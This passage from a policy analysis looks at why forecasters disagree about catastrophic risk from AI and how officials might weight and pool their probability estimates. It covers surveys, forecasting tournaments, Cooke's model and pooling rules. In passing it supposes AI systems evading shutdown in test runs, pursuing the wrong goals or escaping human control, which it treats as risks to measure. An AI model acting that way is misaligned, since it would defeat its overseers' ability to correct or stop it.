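Her reply addresses the suspicion that committed campaigners produced the result. It can't show what the other 85% believe, because even the respondents with little interest in the subject chose to take part. The true median can't be calculated from the responses, but they do give a minimum for the number of worried researchers. In 2023, 38% of 2,704 respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. That is about 1,030 of the roughly 20,000 people contacted. Policymakers can therefore rely on the finding that at least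 about 5% of those contacted put the risk at 10% or more, even if every researcher who ignored the invitation thinks it is zero.

### Whether sceptics just haven't read the research

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. Field wrote to 1,090 people and surveyed 111 with experience in machine learning, most of them academics. He asked how well they knew several concepts and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

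Only 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. (The abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it; 37% knew at least a little about it.) The better respondents knew the concept, the less they agreed that "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in answers to that statement. The difference was larger for scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors). Among those who knew it, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

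These results don't show that learning the concepts makes people worry, because people who are already worried read more about the subject. About 9% of the sample were AI safety researchers. They knew the concepts and strongly rejected the claim that the risks are overstated, so they could account for much of the correlation by themselves.

Field's survey also included an experiment in which respondents read one of four short passages, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one a news article that avoided existential risk. Opinions barely changed, and the effects weren't statistically significant. But only 87 people continued past this stage, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, and a few minutes' reading is a weak test of whether learning more changes people's minds. The adversarial collaboration was a far stronger test, and its sceptics still ended at 0.12%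 after a median of 80 hours. Some researchers would probably worry more if they knew the literature, but unfamiliarity can't explain why others who know it remain unconvinced.

Familiarity is also a poor way to divide respondents into two camps. In Field's survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% must have agreed with both.

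### A danger on which forecasters come closer

Generalists and specialists agree more about whether AI will help someone start an epidemic. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. They also estimated how that chance would change if language models acquired particular abilities or if governments and companies adopted particular safeguards.

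In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, the median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI met certain performance tests, such as matching a team of expert virologists at solving laboratory problems. This fivefold increase is large, but it depends on an ability that people can measure.

The evidence of agreement comes from *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, which models an epidemic started by a lone attacker. It assumes that AI adds ten percentage points to the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The annual probability of such an epidemic then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which means 12,000 more expected deaths a year. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and arrived at similar medians. The panel was small and all its members were very uncertain, but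 there was no sign of the wide gap that separates such groups on extinction.

A later study suggests how evidence can bring forecasters closer together. The research group Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether access to language models makes people better at laboratory work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of a major outbreak converged to a notably narrower range after respondents saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts. Most respondents slightly lowered their estimates.

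The forecasters saw the results and each other's forecasts together, so some may simply have moved towards the group. But people in the 2022 tournament also saw each other's forecasts and hardly changed their own, so the trial probably caused some of the change.

Generalists and specialists can evidently agree about a danger from AI when the question covers a short period, sets a clear threshold and depends on steps that an experiment can test. Questions about extinction by 2100 have none of these advantages. Policymakers can't shorten the period, but they can pay for trials on parts of the question, such as whether AI systems evade shutdown under realistic conditions. Even if the two groups agree, they could still be wrong because both misjudge how quickly AI will improve.

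### What to do about each cause

When two advisers disagree, an official can ask each of them which of the other's premises they reject before deciding how to respond. *Why They Disagree*, an INSEAD working paper about arguments over AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. If the advisers reject a definition, they need a more clearly worded question. If they reject a fact, somebody may be able to check it. If they disagree about how bad a future under AI control would be, that is a moral question for ministers to decide, and forecasting skill gives nobody special authority over it.

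Organisers can correct for an unrepresentative sample by reweighting the answers. Suppose, with invented figures, that experts who attend effective altruism meetups give an average of 10% and other experts give 1%. If 42% of the sample are attendees, the overall average is 4.8%. If attendees make up only 5% of the field, reweighting to match lowers the average to about 1.5%. The lower figure is a better measure of what the field believes, but it isn't necessarily a better estimate of the risk, because attendees may give higher numbers after studying the subject for longer. An official should therefore reweight when the question is whether experts in general support a policy, and ask for both figures when the question is how dangerous AI is.

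No such correction exists when forecasters disagree because they trust different kinds of evidence. Some rely on past rates of change and others on a theory of how advanced AI will behave, and both methods sometimes fail. The official has to decide how much weight to give each method and should be able to explain why. Paying for another round of debate is unlikely to help unless the participants will have new evidence to consider.

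Officials can sometimes accept the disagreement because it doesn't affect their decision. One sceptic in the 2023 study argued that policy should be the same for a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as for a 25% chance, since "both forecasts easily cross the threshold". That goes too far for a measure as drastic as a ban on advanced AI, which might be justified at 25% but not at 1%. The argument is much stronger for testing rules or emergency planning, which a government could adopt without finding out which side is right.

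## Deciding how much weight a track record earns

Some forecasters trust past rates of change, and others trust a theory of advanced AI. An official choosing between them can ask which have been right before. The answer could change the risk estimate a great deal. Superforecasters have the best-documented record of accuracy, and in 2022 their median probability of AI catastrophe by 2100 was about a sixth of the AI experts'.

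### The case for deferring to proven forecasters

A record of accurate predictions is a better guide to forecasting skill than knowledge of the subject. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), an early survey of AI researchers, cites a long-running study in which political experts predicted political outcomes less accurately than crude statistical extrapolations did. According to *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024), superforecasters' pooled forecasts had an error score of 0.146, compared with 0.195 for those of regular forecasters.

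Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, published *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), which compares their forecasts for 16 races, made the day before the election, with prices on the prediction market Polymarket. The superforecasters' average Brier score was 0.086 and the market's was 0.101 (lower is better), assuming the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska. But Iowa alone accounts for about two-fifths of that lead. Democrats won in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, where the superforecasters had given them better odds than the market did, so a general swing to one party could explain much of the result.

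The argument for deferring to forecasters with good track records is that forecasting skill is largely a set of habits that should help with any subject, such as starting from how often similar things have happened and not overreacting to news. Nobody has measured a comparable skill in the people who give high estimates of AI risk. Officials can also check a forecaster's record even if they can't judge a theory of how AI will behave.

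However, that record comes from clearly defined questions that are answered early, as *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* points out, and a good average can hide a consistent error in one field. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms, whose probabilities matched how often events happened overall. But Blizovsky (2026), in the Hebrew article *Study from Tel Aviv University*, adds that the probabilities were too high for military conflicts, international relations and technology, and too low for elections. AI is a counterexample to the idea that forecasters always exaggerate technological change.

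### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

The 2022 tournament provides a more direct test, because 38 of its shorter-term questions had resolved by mid-2025. The questions covered AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The Forecasting Research Institute published a review that September and summarises it in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance between the 50th percentile and the 3rd.

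Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. This also limits what the review can tell a policymaker about disasters. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster 0.38% and another gives it 3%. If it doesn't happen, the evidence favours the lower forecast by only

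0.9962 / 0.97 ≈ 1.027 to 1.

It would take about 86 independent non-events of this kind to favour the forecaster with the lower estimate by 10 to 1, but a single disaster would favour the other by almost 8 to 1.

Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million.

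Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts ÷ superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
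| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

On all four AI questions and both climate questions, the experts expected more technological change than the superforecasters did. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The AI results may therefore partly reflect a general tendency among specialists to expect rapid progress in their own field, and that tendency is no reason to trust them more about catastrophe.

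The institute also checked whether the more accurate participants held different views about long-run risk, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. An official therefore can't settle the argument about AI catastrophe by finding the most accurate participants and adopting their estimate. But with only 38 questions, luck has a large effect on anyone's score, so a modest link between skill and views on risk could go undetected.

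### What the four AI results are worth

Suppose an official wants to turn the four AI results into a weight, and starts out with no preference between the two groups. By Bayes' rule, each result multiplies the odds in the experts' favour by the ratio in the last column. If the results were independent, the combined ratio would be

(21.4 / 9.3) × (25 / 7.2) × (43.5 / 20.1) × (8.6 / 2.3) ≈ 65.

The official would then give the experts 65 times as much weight as the superforecasters, or 98.5% of the total.

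A ratio of 65 is far too high, mainly because the four results largely reflect one surprise. Language models improved faster than expected after 2022, which raised their scores on every test. If the four outcomes together carried only as much information as one, the ratio would be about 2.8, the fourth root of 65. If they carried as much as one and a half independent outcomes, it would be about 5. The right ratio is probably near the bottom of the range from 2.8 to 65.

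A group's median also doesn't show how much its members disagreed. Suppose three superforecasters gave an outcome probabilities of 2%, 9% and 40%. Their median is 9%, but an official who picked one of the three forecasts at random would get 17% on average. If the superforecasters' answers were spread out like this, the evidence against a typical member is weaker than the medians suggest.

The calculation also uses only the questions on which the experts did better, but the two groups did equally well across all 38. Questions about AI are more relevant to AI risk than questions about hydrogen prices, so it is reasonable to give them extra weight, but not to ignore the rest.

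Even a perfect record of predicting AI progress wouldn't show that someone can predict harm. A forecaster can foresee that an AI will win a gold medal in mathematics and still be wrong about whether such systems will escape human control. It therefore makes more sense to correct the superforecasters' expectations of progress but keep their views on how dangerous that progress would be. When they assumed roughly human-level AI by 2070, their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction rose from 0.38% to above 1.5%. That is about half the experts' 3%, up from an eighth. The experts' estimate would probably rise on the same assumption, reopening some of the gap. But the correction raises the superforecasters' estimate substantially, without requiring policymakers to decide that the experts are better judges of catastrophic risk.

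Judging by the 2022 tournament alone, it seems defensible to weight the experts two or three to one on how fast AI will improve. The tournament gives no good reason to weight the two groups unequally on whether AI will kill people.

If the official takes a simple weighted average, giving the experts more weight changes the estimate less than the size of the weights might lead one to expect. For AI catastrophe by 2100, equal weights give about 7%, weighting the experts three to one gives 9.5%, and weighting them 65 to one gives just under 12%. Weighting the superforecasters 65 to one has a larger proportional effect, lowering the estimate to 2.3%.

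### Newer evidence about the same groups

Superforecasters no longer seem to expect slower AI progress than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the eighth wave of its expert panel, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a professional in the top tenth on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system also had to cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

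The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the superforecasters expect it in 2047 and the experts in 2050. This three-year difference is trivial, since the experts gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the experts expect this by 2030.

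On a ten-point scale of AI's likely impact by 2040, superforecasters raised their average forecast by 0.39 points in nine months and experts raised theirs by 0.20. An official who discounts superforecasters in late 2026 because they underestimated AI in 2022 is penalising them for an error they have largely corrected.

Both groups may still be underestimating how fast AI is improving. They expected the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a figure of three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

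Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, argues that AI is an anomaly, a field where forecasting techniques that work elsewhere seem to fail. He writes that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. AI solved one in September. A single miss proves little, because things with a 5% chance do happen, and some experts doubt that there is a forecasting problem at all. But Alexander says that forecasters have erred in the same direction every year, which is harder to explain as bad luck.

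The same breakthrough favours the AI risk sceptics in another comparison. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the sceptics had thought a result of this kind by 2030 twice as likely as the concerned participants did. The breakthrough is therefore two-to-one evidence for the sceptics, who put the probability of existential catastrophe at 0.12%. Few people who worry about AI risk would accept that this makes the sceptics twice as credible about extinction. People who worry about AI risk should be equally cautious about the four results that favoured the experts.

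Another test involves people unusually worried about AI. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, reviewed forecasts for 2025 by 421 people who answered an AI Digest survey. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters thought that such machines had more than a 10% chance of leading to extremely bad outcomes.

| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Median | Result |
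|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Score on Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| OpenAI raises its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk to "high" | 30% chance | Yes |
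| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

These respondents predicted test scores fairly well but were less accurate about money, danger and public opinion. Epoch AI suggests this is because they had less good data to extrapolate from in those areas. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. So in this survey too, accuracy over one year didn't indicate who was right about the longer run.

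### AI systems with a track record

AI systems now have strong forecasting records themselves. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 on the institute's ForecastBench test, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* notes that superforecasters had predicted AI would beat their score in 2028, while experts had predicted 2030 and the public 2033. If AI pulls ahead before 2028, all three forecasts will have been too late, but the superforecasters' will have been the closest.

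Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. It also points out that one earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices the institute had shown it. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but these are fair criticisms.

A live contest avoids most of these problems. Metaculus pits a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI systems, which can't see the professionals' answers. The professionals led by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that they led by only 0.26 in the summer, well within the range of chance.

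Officials can therefore get good short-run forecasts cheaply. But this record doesn't show that the systems' estimates for 2100 are reliable, and it may not even apply to conditional questions about the near future. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier.

### Cooke's formula for weighting experts

Officials can calculate weights with Roger Cooke's classical model, published in 1991, instead of choosing them by impression. The model bases the weights on how experts do on test questions to which only the analysts know the answers. For each unknown quantity, experts usually give a low, a middle and a high figure. The true value should have, in their view, a 5% chance of being below the low figure, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the high one. If an expert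 is well calibrated, about 5% of the true values should fall below the low figure, 45% between the low and middle figures, 45% between the middle and high figures, and 5% above the high figure.

Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out how the scoring works. For N test questions, the mismatch is

T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ),

where pₖ is the expected share of answers in interval k and sₖ is the actual share. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance. A second score, for information, is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower. An expert's weight is proportional to the two scores multiplied together, and experts whose calibration is below a cut-off get no weight at all.

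With 20 test questions, the expected counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1. An expert whose actual counts are 1, 10, 8 and 1 has a T of 0.22 and a calibration score of 0.97. An overconfident expert might have counts of 4, 6, 6 and 4, meaning that eight answers fell outside the expert's ranges when only two should have. That gives a T of 12.4 and a calibration score of 0.006. Even if the overconfident expert's information score is twice as high, the first expert gets about 99% of the weight.

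Analysts have used the method to estimate how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels and how dangerous volcanoes are. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) used test questions about past changes in food prices to weight experts' forecasts of future ones, so the test closely resembled the task.

The best-known evidence for the method comes from 45 studies that Cooke and a colleague, Goossens, compared. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 44 of the studies, and higher than both equal weights and the best expert alone in 27. But Cooke and Goossens judged the results with the same formula and test questions that they had used to set the weights, which gave performance weights an advantage.

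In Metaculus's summer 2026 contest, the ten best AI systems finished 0.26 points behind the professionals, while a team of all 274 systems finished 12.08 points behind. In the spring round, Metaculus had chosen its ten systems by their results on questions that the professionals didn't answer. Selecting by past performance can clearly help when the new questions resemble the old ones and there are many of both.

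It is hard to tell skill from luck with few test questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an argument by Bolger and Rowe that ten questions aren't enough to show whether experts are calibrated. They calculate that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgements. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) tested Cooke's weights on a panel of language models answering exam questions. With five test questions per subject, the panel was right 85.85% of the time using Cooke's weights and 86.52% using a simpler "global" weighting. With fifty, Cooke's weights did better, at 87.42% compared with 86.78%.

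### Test questions for AI risk

Cooke's method is particularly hard to apply to AI because so many questions about AI depend on how fast the technology improves. Calleo shows that linked questions provide less information than the same number of independent ones. In three social-science studies, 18 to 21 test questions were worth only 11 to 13 independent ones. In the standard format, if the forecast errors on every pair of questions have a correlation of at least ρ, any number of questions is worth at most 3.684/ρ independent ones. That ceiling is about 15 at a correlation of 0.25 and about seven at 0.5, so at 0.5 an official might learn no more from a hundred AI benchmarks than from seven unrelated questions.

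Ignoring these links can be very unfair to experts. In Calleo's simulations, a test meant to reject only 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. One shared surprise can make a good forecaster look unskilled, and the progress of language models after 2022 may have been such a surprise for superforecasters.

Test questions for AI risk should therefore cover several subjects and resemble the steps that could lead to disaster. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* adds that questions about the future are preferable to questions about the past. Organisers could ask how much AI-enabled fraud will cost next year, how far AI will improve novices' results in a laboratory trial, in what share of test runs a model will evade shutdown, or how many days a government will take to restrict a model after a serious incident. The answers would start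 to show who understands how AI behaves, how damage spreads and how people respond, the main points on which sceptics and worried forecasters disagree. Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend more support for tournaments on intermediate milestones.

A forecaster's track record, even on a good set of questions, should earn weight only on the subjects those questions test. Someone who accurately predicts how quickly governments restrict faulty models deserves more weight on whether people would contain an AI disaster, but that record is little evidence of how well they can predict how often AI systems will pursue the wrong goals. An official using a stepwise model like Carlsmith's could weight forecasters separately at each step, and equally where no relevant test exists.

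More of the 2022 tournament's questions will be settled in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If Bostrom does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 0.99/0.91, or about 1.09 to 1. This question could therefore raise the experts' standing considerably but lower it only slightly.

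### Scoring forecasters on predicting one another

For extinction itself, officials would have to fall back on reciprocal scoring, which Karger and colleagues proposed for forecasts that nobody can check in time.

Scoring forecasters on their predictions of each other's forecasts can penalise accuracy. Suppose the organisers in 2022 had scored superforecasters on how well they predicted another superforecaster team's probability that AI would reach gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. The other team's median would probably have been close to 2.3%, so someone who privately believed 20% would have scored better by saying 2%, although 20% turned out to be the better forecast. An official who used those scores as weights would have given the people who foresaw the result less influence than the others.

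Reciprocal scores can still identify participants who are careless or answer almost at random, and an official could reasonably give those people less weight. But the scores can't show whether superforecasters or experts are closer to the truth. Organisers could learn more by asking each group to predict the other's median and main reasons. A worried expert who can do this accurately for the sceptics has at least understood the view they reject, so an official has some reason to give that expert more weight than a colleague who can't.

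## Combining the estimates into one number

Officials who have decided how much weight each forecaster deserves still need a rule for combining the probabilities into one. The choice of rule can matter more than the weights. At the end of the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the sceptics' median estimate of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.12%, and the concerned group's was 20%. With equal weights, averaging the probabilities gives 10.06%, while taking the geometric mean of the odds gives about 1.70%, roughly a sixfold difference.

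### Four pooling rules

The simplest rule is the weighted arithmetic mean. If the probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on, and the weights w₁, w₂ and so on add up to 1, the pooled probability is

w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

With equal weights, the average of 0.12% and 20% is 10.06%. The median is the same, because the median of two numbers is their midpoint.

The geometric mean of odds, also called logarithmic pooling, multiplies odds instead of adding probabilities. If each person's odds are o = p / (1 − p), the pooled odds are

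o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × …

The sceptics' odds are 1 to 832 and the concerned group's are 1 to 4. With equal weights, the pooled odds are 1 to √(832 × 4), or about 1 to 58, a probability of 1.70%. Neyman (2024) explains in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* that this is equivalent to averaging the log odds, a natural unit for the strength of evidence. By Bayes' rule, a finding with a given likelihood ratio adds the same amount to anyone's log odds.

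Analysts can extremise a pooled estimate by raising its odds to a power greater than 1, which pushes the probability away from 50%. With a power of 2, odds of 1 to 58 become about 1 to 3,300, or 0.03%.

The table also applies the rules to the earlier example of five people who answer 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 10% and 50%.

| Rule, with equal weights | 0.12% and 20% | Five answers |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 10.06% | 12.3% |
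| Median | 10.06% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.70% | 2.2% |
| The same, extremised with a power of 2 | 0.03% | 0.05% |

High estimates dominate the arithmetic mean even when they get little weight. An official who gives the concerned group a weight of only 5% gets

0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 0.12% ≈ 1.1%,

which is about nine times the sceptics' figure. The geometric mean with the same weights is 0.16%. To bring it up to 1.1%, the official would have to give the concerned group a weight of 42%.

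Elkin and Pettigrew conclude in *Opinion Pooling* that no rule for combining estimates works for every occasion, though philosophers and statisticians have looked for one. The right choice depends on why the forecasters differ and how the official will use the number.

### The case for the arithmetic mean

*Average probabilities, not log odds* describes a situation in which the arithmetic mean is exactly right. Someone believes that one of several advisers has a roughly correct model of the world and that the others add nothing, but can't tell which adviser it is. Under the laws of probability, that person's own estimate should be the arithmetic mean of the advisers' estimates, with each weighted by the chance that its adviser is the right one.

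The dispute about AI catastrophe is fairly close to that situation. The two groups in 2023 had heard each other's arguments and still disagreed about how the world works, so a compromise between their views may not describe any plausible world. The arithmetic mean also suits decisions about expected harm. A 50% chance that the risk is 20% should worry a government about as much as a known risk of 10%, and the average barely changes whether the risk in the other 50% of cases is 0.12% or 0.0001%.

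Another advantage of the arithmetic mean is that the pooled parts add up to the pooled whole. In the 2023 study, the concerned group's median was 12% for AI deliberately causing extinction and 0.5% for people using AI to cause it. The sceptics' medians were 0.02% and 0.03%. If two advisers held these views and the two routes were mutually exclusive, pooling each route separately by the geometric mean of odds would give 0.52% and 0.12%, a total of 0.64%. Adding each adviser's figures before pooling would give 0.84%. The arithmetic mean gives 6.3% either way.

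An official can lose this advantage by changing the weights from one event to another. For example, an official might use the 2022 tournament's AI experts for extinction (3%) and its superforecasters for catastrophe (2.13%). That would make the death of nearly everybody more likely than the death of at least a tenth of humanity. Using different weights for each step of a chain like Carlsmith's doesn't cause this problem, because each step's probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

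The arithmetic mean works badly when a high estimate is a mistake. A reader of *Average probabilities, not log odds* imagined nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth who puts it at one in ten. The mean is about one in 100, which would make the tickets a bargain. Another reader replied with a case in which the odd one out is right. Nine people put the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence at one in 100 million, because the sequence is long. The tenth says one in ten, having looked up the sequence and found it in every known variant of the COVID-19 virus. The numbers are the same in both cases, so any formula that uses only the numbers will give the same answer.

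The median protects against a few careless or extreme answers, so it is a sensible default for a large survey. It works much less well when opinion splits into two camps. By the end of the 2023 study, the highest estimate among the 11 sceptics was 2% and the lowest among the 11 concerned participants was 2.4%. The median of all 22 is therefore 2.2%, which depends on two people who were unusual for their groups and which hardly anyone in either group believed. If the organisers had recruited twice as many sceptics, the median would have been a sceptic's answer, so recruitment decides the result even if nobody intends it to.

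### When a low estimate carries information

Neyman defends the geometric mean with the example of a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, sees nothing and gives it a 0.04% chance, splitting the rest equally between the other two. A second expert does the same for the second bed. The monster is almost certainly under the third bed, but the arithmetic mean gives that bed only 50%, while the geometric mean gives it about 95%. The geometric mean gives more weight to each expert's very low number, which came from having looked.

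There is no direct way to check whether AI will cause extinction. A very low estimate may come from strong evidence, or it may just be the forecaster's starting point. *Average probabilities, not log odds* illustrates this with 20 tosses of a coin. One expert gives every possible sequence the same chance, about one in a million. Another gives 10% to one particular sequence. The second expert is claiming special knowledge, although the first has the more extreme number. Many sceptics see extinction by 2100 as one specific and surprising outcome among many, so their 0.12% may be a default like the first expert's. The concerned group would say that confidently predicting survival is the extraordinary claim. An official who uses the geometric mean on the grounds that low estimates deserve more weight has partly sided with the sceptics in this disagreement.

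The geometric mean is also very sensitive to the lowest answer. At the start of the 2023 study, one sceptic gave 0.0000001%. Pooling that answer equally with 20% gives 0.0016%, about a thousandth of the result from pooling 0.12% with 20%. The arithmetic mean would fall only from 10.06% to 10.00%.

A single estimate of exactly 0% makes the pooled estimate 0%, however many other people respond and however little weight that estimate has, because zero odds multiplied by anything are zero. A single estimate of 100% likewise makes the pooled estimate 100%. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) therefore defines the rule only for people who rule nothing out. In practice, people enter 0 because they are rounding. Replacing the zero with a small number doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends heavily on the number chosen. Pooling 20% with 0.1% gives 1.6%, while pooling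 it with 0.0001% gives 0.05%. Organisers should go back to anyone who enters 0 and ask for the smallest probability they would defend.

### Pooling before or after new evidence

The main theoretical argument for the geometric mean is that it is externally Bayesian. This means that if all the forecasters learn the same new fact and agree on its likelihood ratio, pooling their old estimates and then updating gives the same answer as updating each estimate and then pooling.

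Suppose a finding is five times as probable if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. Pooling estimates of 0.12% and 20% by taking the geometric mean of their odds gives about 1 to 58, and the finding raises this to 5 to 58, or 8.0%. If the forecasters update before pooling, the sceptics' estimate rises to 0.60% and the concerned group's to 55.6%, and the geometric mean of their odds again gives 8.0%. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities gives 36% if pooling comes first and 28% if updating does.

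Dietrich and List point out that somebody could exploit such a gap. A company with worrying test results could choose to release them just before or just after a panel pooled its forecasts, depending on which suited it. (Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, describes external Bayesianity as meaning that the order of combining the experts makes no difference. That is a separate property, and neither rule has it if an analyst combines three people two at a time with equal weights.)

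No formula for combining estimates has every desirable property. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* cites a result that a rule can't both be externally Bayesian (give the same answer whether new evidence is applied before or after combining) and keep the parts consistent with the whole. It also reports that several statisticians doubt this matters, because a pooled probability isn't any one person's belief and needn't behave like one. Their argument seems right for a published summary of opinion, but it is less convincing for a government, which has to act on the number as if it were its own belief and will keep receiving new evidence.

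The arithmetic mean fails the test above only because the weights stayed at 50% each. The concerned group already thought a catastrophe was more likely than the sceptics did, so it gave the finding a probability about 1.8 times as high as theirs. If an official raises that group's weight in proportion, from 50% to 64%, the result is 36% in either order.

### Bayesian model averaging

Changing the weights in this way is called Bayesian model averaging. Each model starts with some weight. The analyst multiplies that weight by the probability the model gave to a set of data that every model tried to predict, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

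new weight of a model ∝ old weight × P(data | model).

The pooled probability is then the average of the estimates, using the new weights. If two weather models have each made a daily rain forecast for the last 300 days, analysts can soon tell from the data which model deserves more weight, and two analysts who began with different preferences will come to agree.

The estimates of AI risk can't be combined by weighting each one by how well it predicted past events. A survey median isn't a model and gives a probability only for what the survey asked about. Carlsmith's steps imply little about what should have happened by now. As Lohn notes, existential risks from AI have no history of repeated events to learn from.

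Years without a catastrophe favour the sceptics only slightly. If the concerned group's 20% risk by 2100 is spread evenly over the period, ten safe years raise the sceptics' weight from 50% to only 50.7%. The four AI results from the 2022 tournament are more informative, but only about the pace of AI progress.

When analysts say they have averaged a survey, a tournament and a model, they have almost certainly chosen the weights by judgement. This is legitimate and often the only option, but the result lacks the authority of Bayesian model averaging, and calling it that would mislead a minister. Analysts should state their weights and show how the result changes under different ones. For example, if the concerned group's estimate is 20% and the other group's is 0.12%, giving the concerned group a weight of 5%, 25% or 50% produces an arithmetic mean of 1.1%, 5.1% or 10.1%.

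### Shared evidence and double counting

Any average can be too cautious when forecasters know different things. Neyman gives the example of two experts who know nothing about how a coin is weighted and put the chance of heads on the next toss at one in two. Each then sees a toss come up heads and raises the estimate to two in three. The right pooled estimate is also two in three if they saw the same toss, but three in four if they saw different tosses, because two heads are stronger evidence than one. The arithmetic and geometric means both give two in three in either case.

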